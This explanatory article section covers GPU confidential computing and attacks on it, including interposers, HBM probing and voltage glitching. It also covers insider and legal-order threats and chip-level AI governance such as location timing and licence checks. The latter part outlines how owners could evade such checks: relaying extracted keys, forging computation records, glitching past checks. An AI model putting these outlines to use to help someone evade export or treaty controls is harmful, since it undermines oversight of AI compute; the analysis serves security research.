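Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that the H100 doesn't encrypt this memory. Instead, the GPU sets aside a large protected region, for example 90% of its memory, and uses access rules to stop the host from reading it directly. NVIDIA publishes few details, so the researchers inferred this from patents, public documents and experiments. The 2024 survey predicted that the H100 would encrypt this memory too, but the 2025 account is more convincing because the survey's prediction was a guess from an early white paper.

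Someone who reached the wires inside the package would therefore see the weights unencrypted, without needing the equality trick. NVIDIA's threat model excludes probing HBM, which Gu and colleagues describe as technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Those obstacles are strong protection against a technician with an hour, but an owner with a laboratory and spare GPUs might accept the losses.

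Packaging the memory this way makes the TEE.fail approach impractical against the GPU. But the processor beside it still has ordinary memory modules, and a forged statement from that processor was enough to get around the GPU's protections without attacking the GPU itself.

### Has anyone glitched a data-centre GPU?

No public work seems to have done so with a physical attack. The nearest results are on edge hardware. The Jetson AGX Thor, one of the boards in *FATCAT*, has a GPU of the same Blackwell generation as NVIDIA's recent data-centre chips, but the chip is much smaller and its memory is in separate packages.

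*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* suggests a possible attack through the voltage regulator. In VoltPillager, an attack on Intel processors, a device on the motherboard sent false commands to the regulator and controlled the processor's voltage precisely enough to break SGX. A GPU card also has a voltage regulator, but the survey leaves open whether an attacker could send it similar commands, and whether the resulting errors would reduce a model's accuracy or reveal a key on an H100.

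Cooling would be one practical obstacle. Without its heat sink, even the small Thor board overheated and shut down under realistic language-model workloads unless it had proper external cooling. A data-centre GPU can draw hundreds of watts, so the attacker would need a replacement cooler that leaves room for the coil, and other people would expect the server to keep working.

The lack of experiments may also be due to price, since few researchers can afford to ruin data-centre GPUs. The absence of published attacks is therefore weak evidence that the chips would withstand an attack.

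The survey also found too little in NVIDIA's published material to judge whether confidential mode stops an operator from lowering the H100's voltage by software.

### Insiders, small hosts and legal orders

Installing an interposer at a large cloud provider is risky for an insider, who has to bring it in, take a server out of service to fit it, run software on that server and retrieve the results. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls this a "loud" attack because so many people might notice or report it. If the insider gets the interposer running, extracting a key takes about 15 minutes, according to the essay.

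A government order to the operator would attract less attention, because the operator controls the network and the firmware around the protected machine, and a secrecy order could stop it from telling the customer. The essay also supposes, in a passage described there as speculation, that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the processors they sell, which a government might demand too.

The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025 and takes a more modest view of its purpose. Glaze sees the technology as a way to make forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive, and thinks that not trusting the host at all is a bad threat model. A big cloud provider would lose far more if it were caught stealing data once than it could gain by stealing.

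That argument is weaker for smaller hosts. At a company with a few racks of GPUs, one person may own and administer the servers and hold the keys to the room, so nobody else could report an attack. The company also has less reputation to lose, and copying one valuable model could earn it more than the whole business is worth. A signed list of its processors would prove only that an unfamiliar company owns them.

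Some computing networks let anyone join with a server at home. WireTap used a forged attestation statement to join the test network of one, Secret Network, and received the secret from which the network's encryption keys are derived. According to the essay, every network that published a response to WireTap and TEE.fail either already had other admission checks or added them, so the operators who relied most on attestation alone no longer do.

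### Chips that enforce rules on their owners

Some proposals for AI governance go further and treat the chip's owner as the attacker. A chip might prove its location, so that an exporter can tell if someone has smuggled it into a forbidden country. It might stop working unless a regulator renews its licence. Under a treaty, it might sign a record of the computations it has run, so that inspectors can look for forbidden training.

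The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to have location verification and exporters to report signs of tampering. In August 2025, NVIDIA argued against building back doors and kill switches into chips because hackers and hostile states could use them too. That objection is strongest against a remote off switch, since a chip that only responds to location checks gives an intruder much less to exploit.

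One way to check location is to time a reply. A verification server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the server measures the delay *t*. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be no farther away than

*c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres.

The location calculation is valid only if the key is still in the chip. An owner who has extracted the key can leave it on a cheap computer in a permitted country and ship the chip elsewhere. The owner could also use the key to sign a false record of the chip's computations. TEE.fail extracted keys from Intel's processors and forged signatures with them, but it did not extract a GPU's own key.

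A signed list of owners can't solve this problem, because the owner may be the attacker. Guarding the building doesn't help either if the owner employs the guards.

The server's owner has every advantage that an edge device's owner has, and usually more money. A $250,000 laser bench like the one Plin used adds only $250 per chip if the owner uses it on a thousand chips.

A mechanism survives better if the attack has to be repeated on every chip. Suppose each chip has its own key, and extracting one takes a week at a laboratory bench. A smuggler with 10,000 chips and one bench would need about 192 years. If all the chips shared the same key, one week would be enough. A software flaw like the one in AMD's Milan processors would be nearly as bad, because an owner can run the same program on every chip.

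The owner can also get past a licence check without extracting anything from the chip. An implant that glitches the chip past the check, like the one for the Nintendo Switch, may be enough. A data-centre GPU may be much better protected than the Switch's chip, but an implant for it would also be worth far more.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a project to build a better chip, one that never stores its signing key. The chip recreates the key from tiny manufacturing differences in its silicon. Probing the chip tends to destroy those differences. A reader objected that this makes extracting the key infeasible only under stated assumptions, and the essay was reworded in response. The signing chip alone is a four-year programme, and a full open-source processor around it still needs a feasibility study.

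Until such chips exist, a treaty could rely on inspectors as well as on the protections built into chips. A seal or wire mesh is useful if it shows an inspector that someone has tried to get in, even if it can't keep a determined owner out. The inspectors would have to visit in person, count the chips, and examine the broken ones too, because an owner could otherwise hide a chip damaged in a failed extraction among them. This would work for a state that wants to look compliant, but it wouldn't restrain one that has refused inspections and already has the chips.
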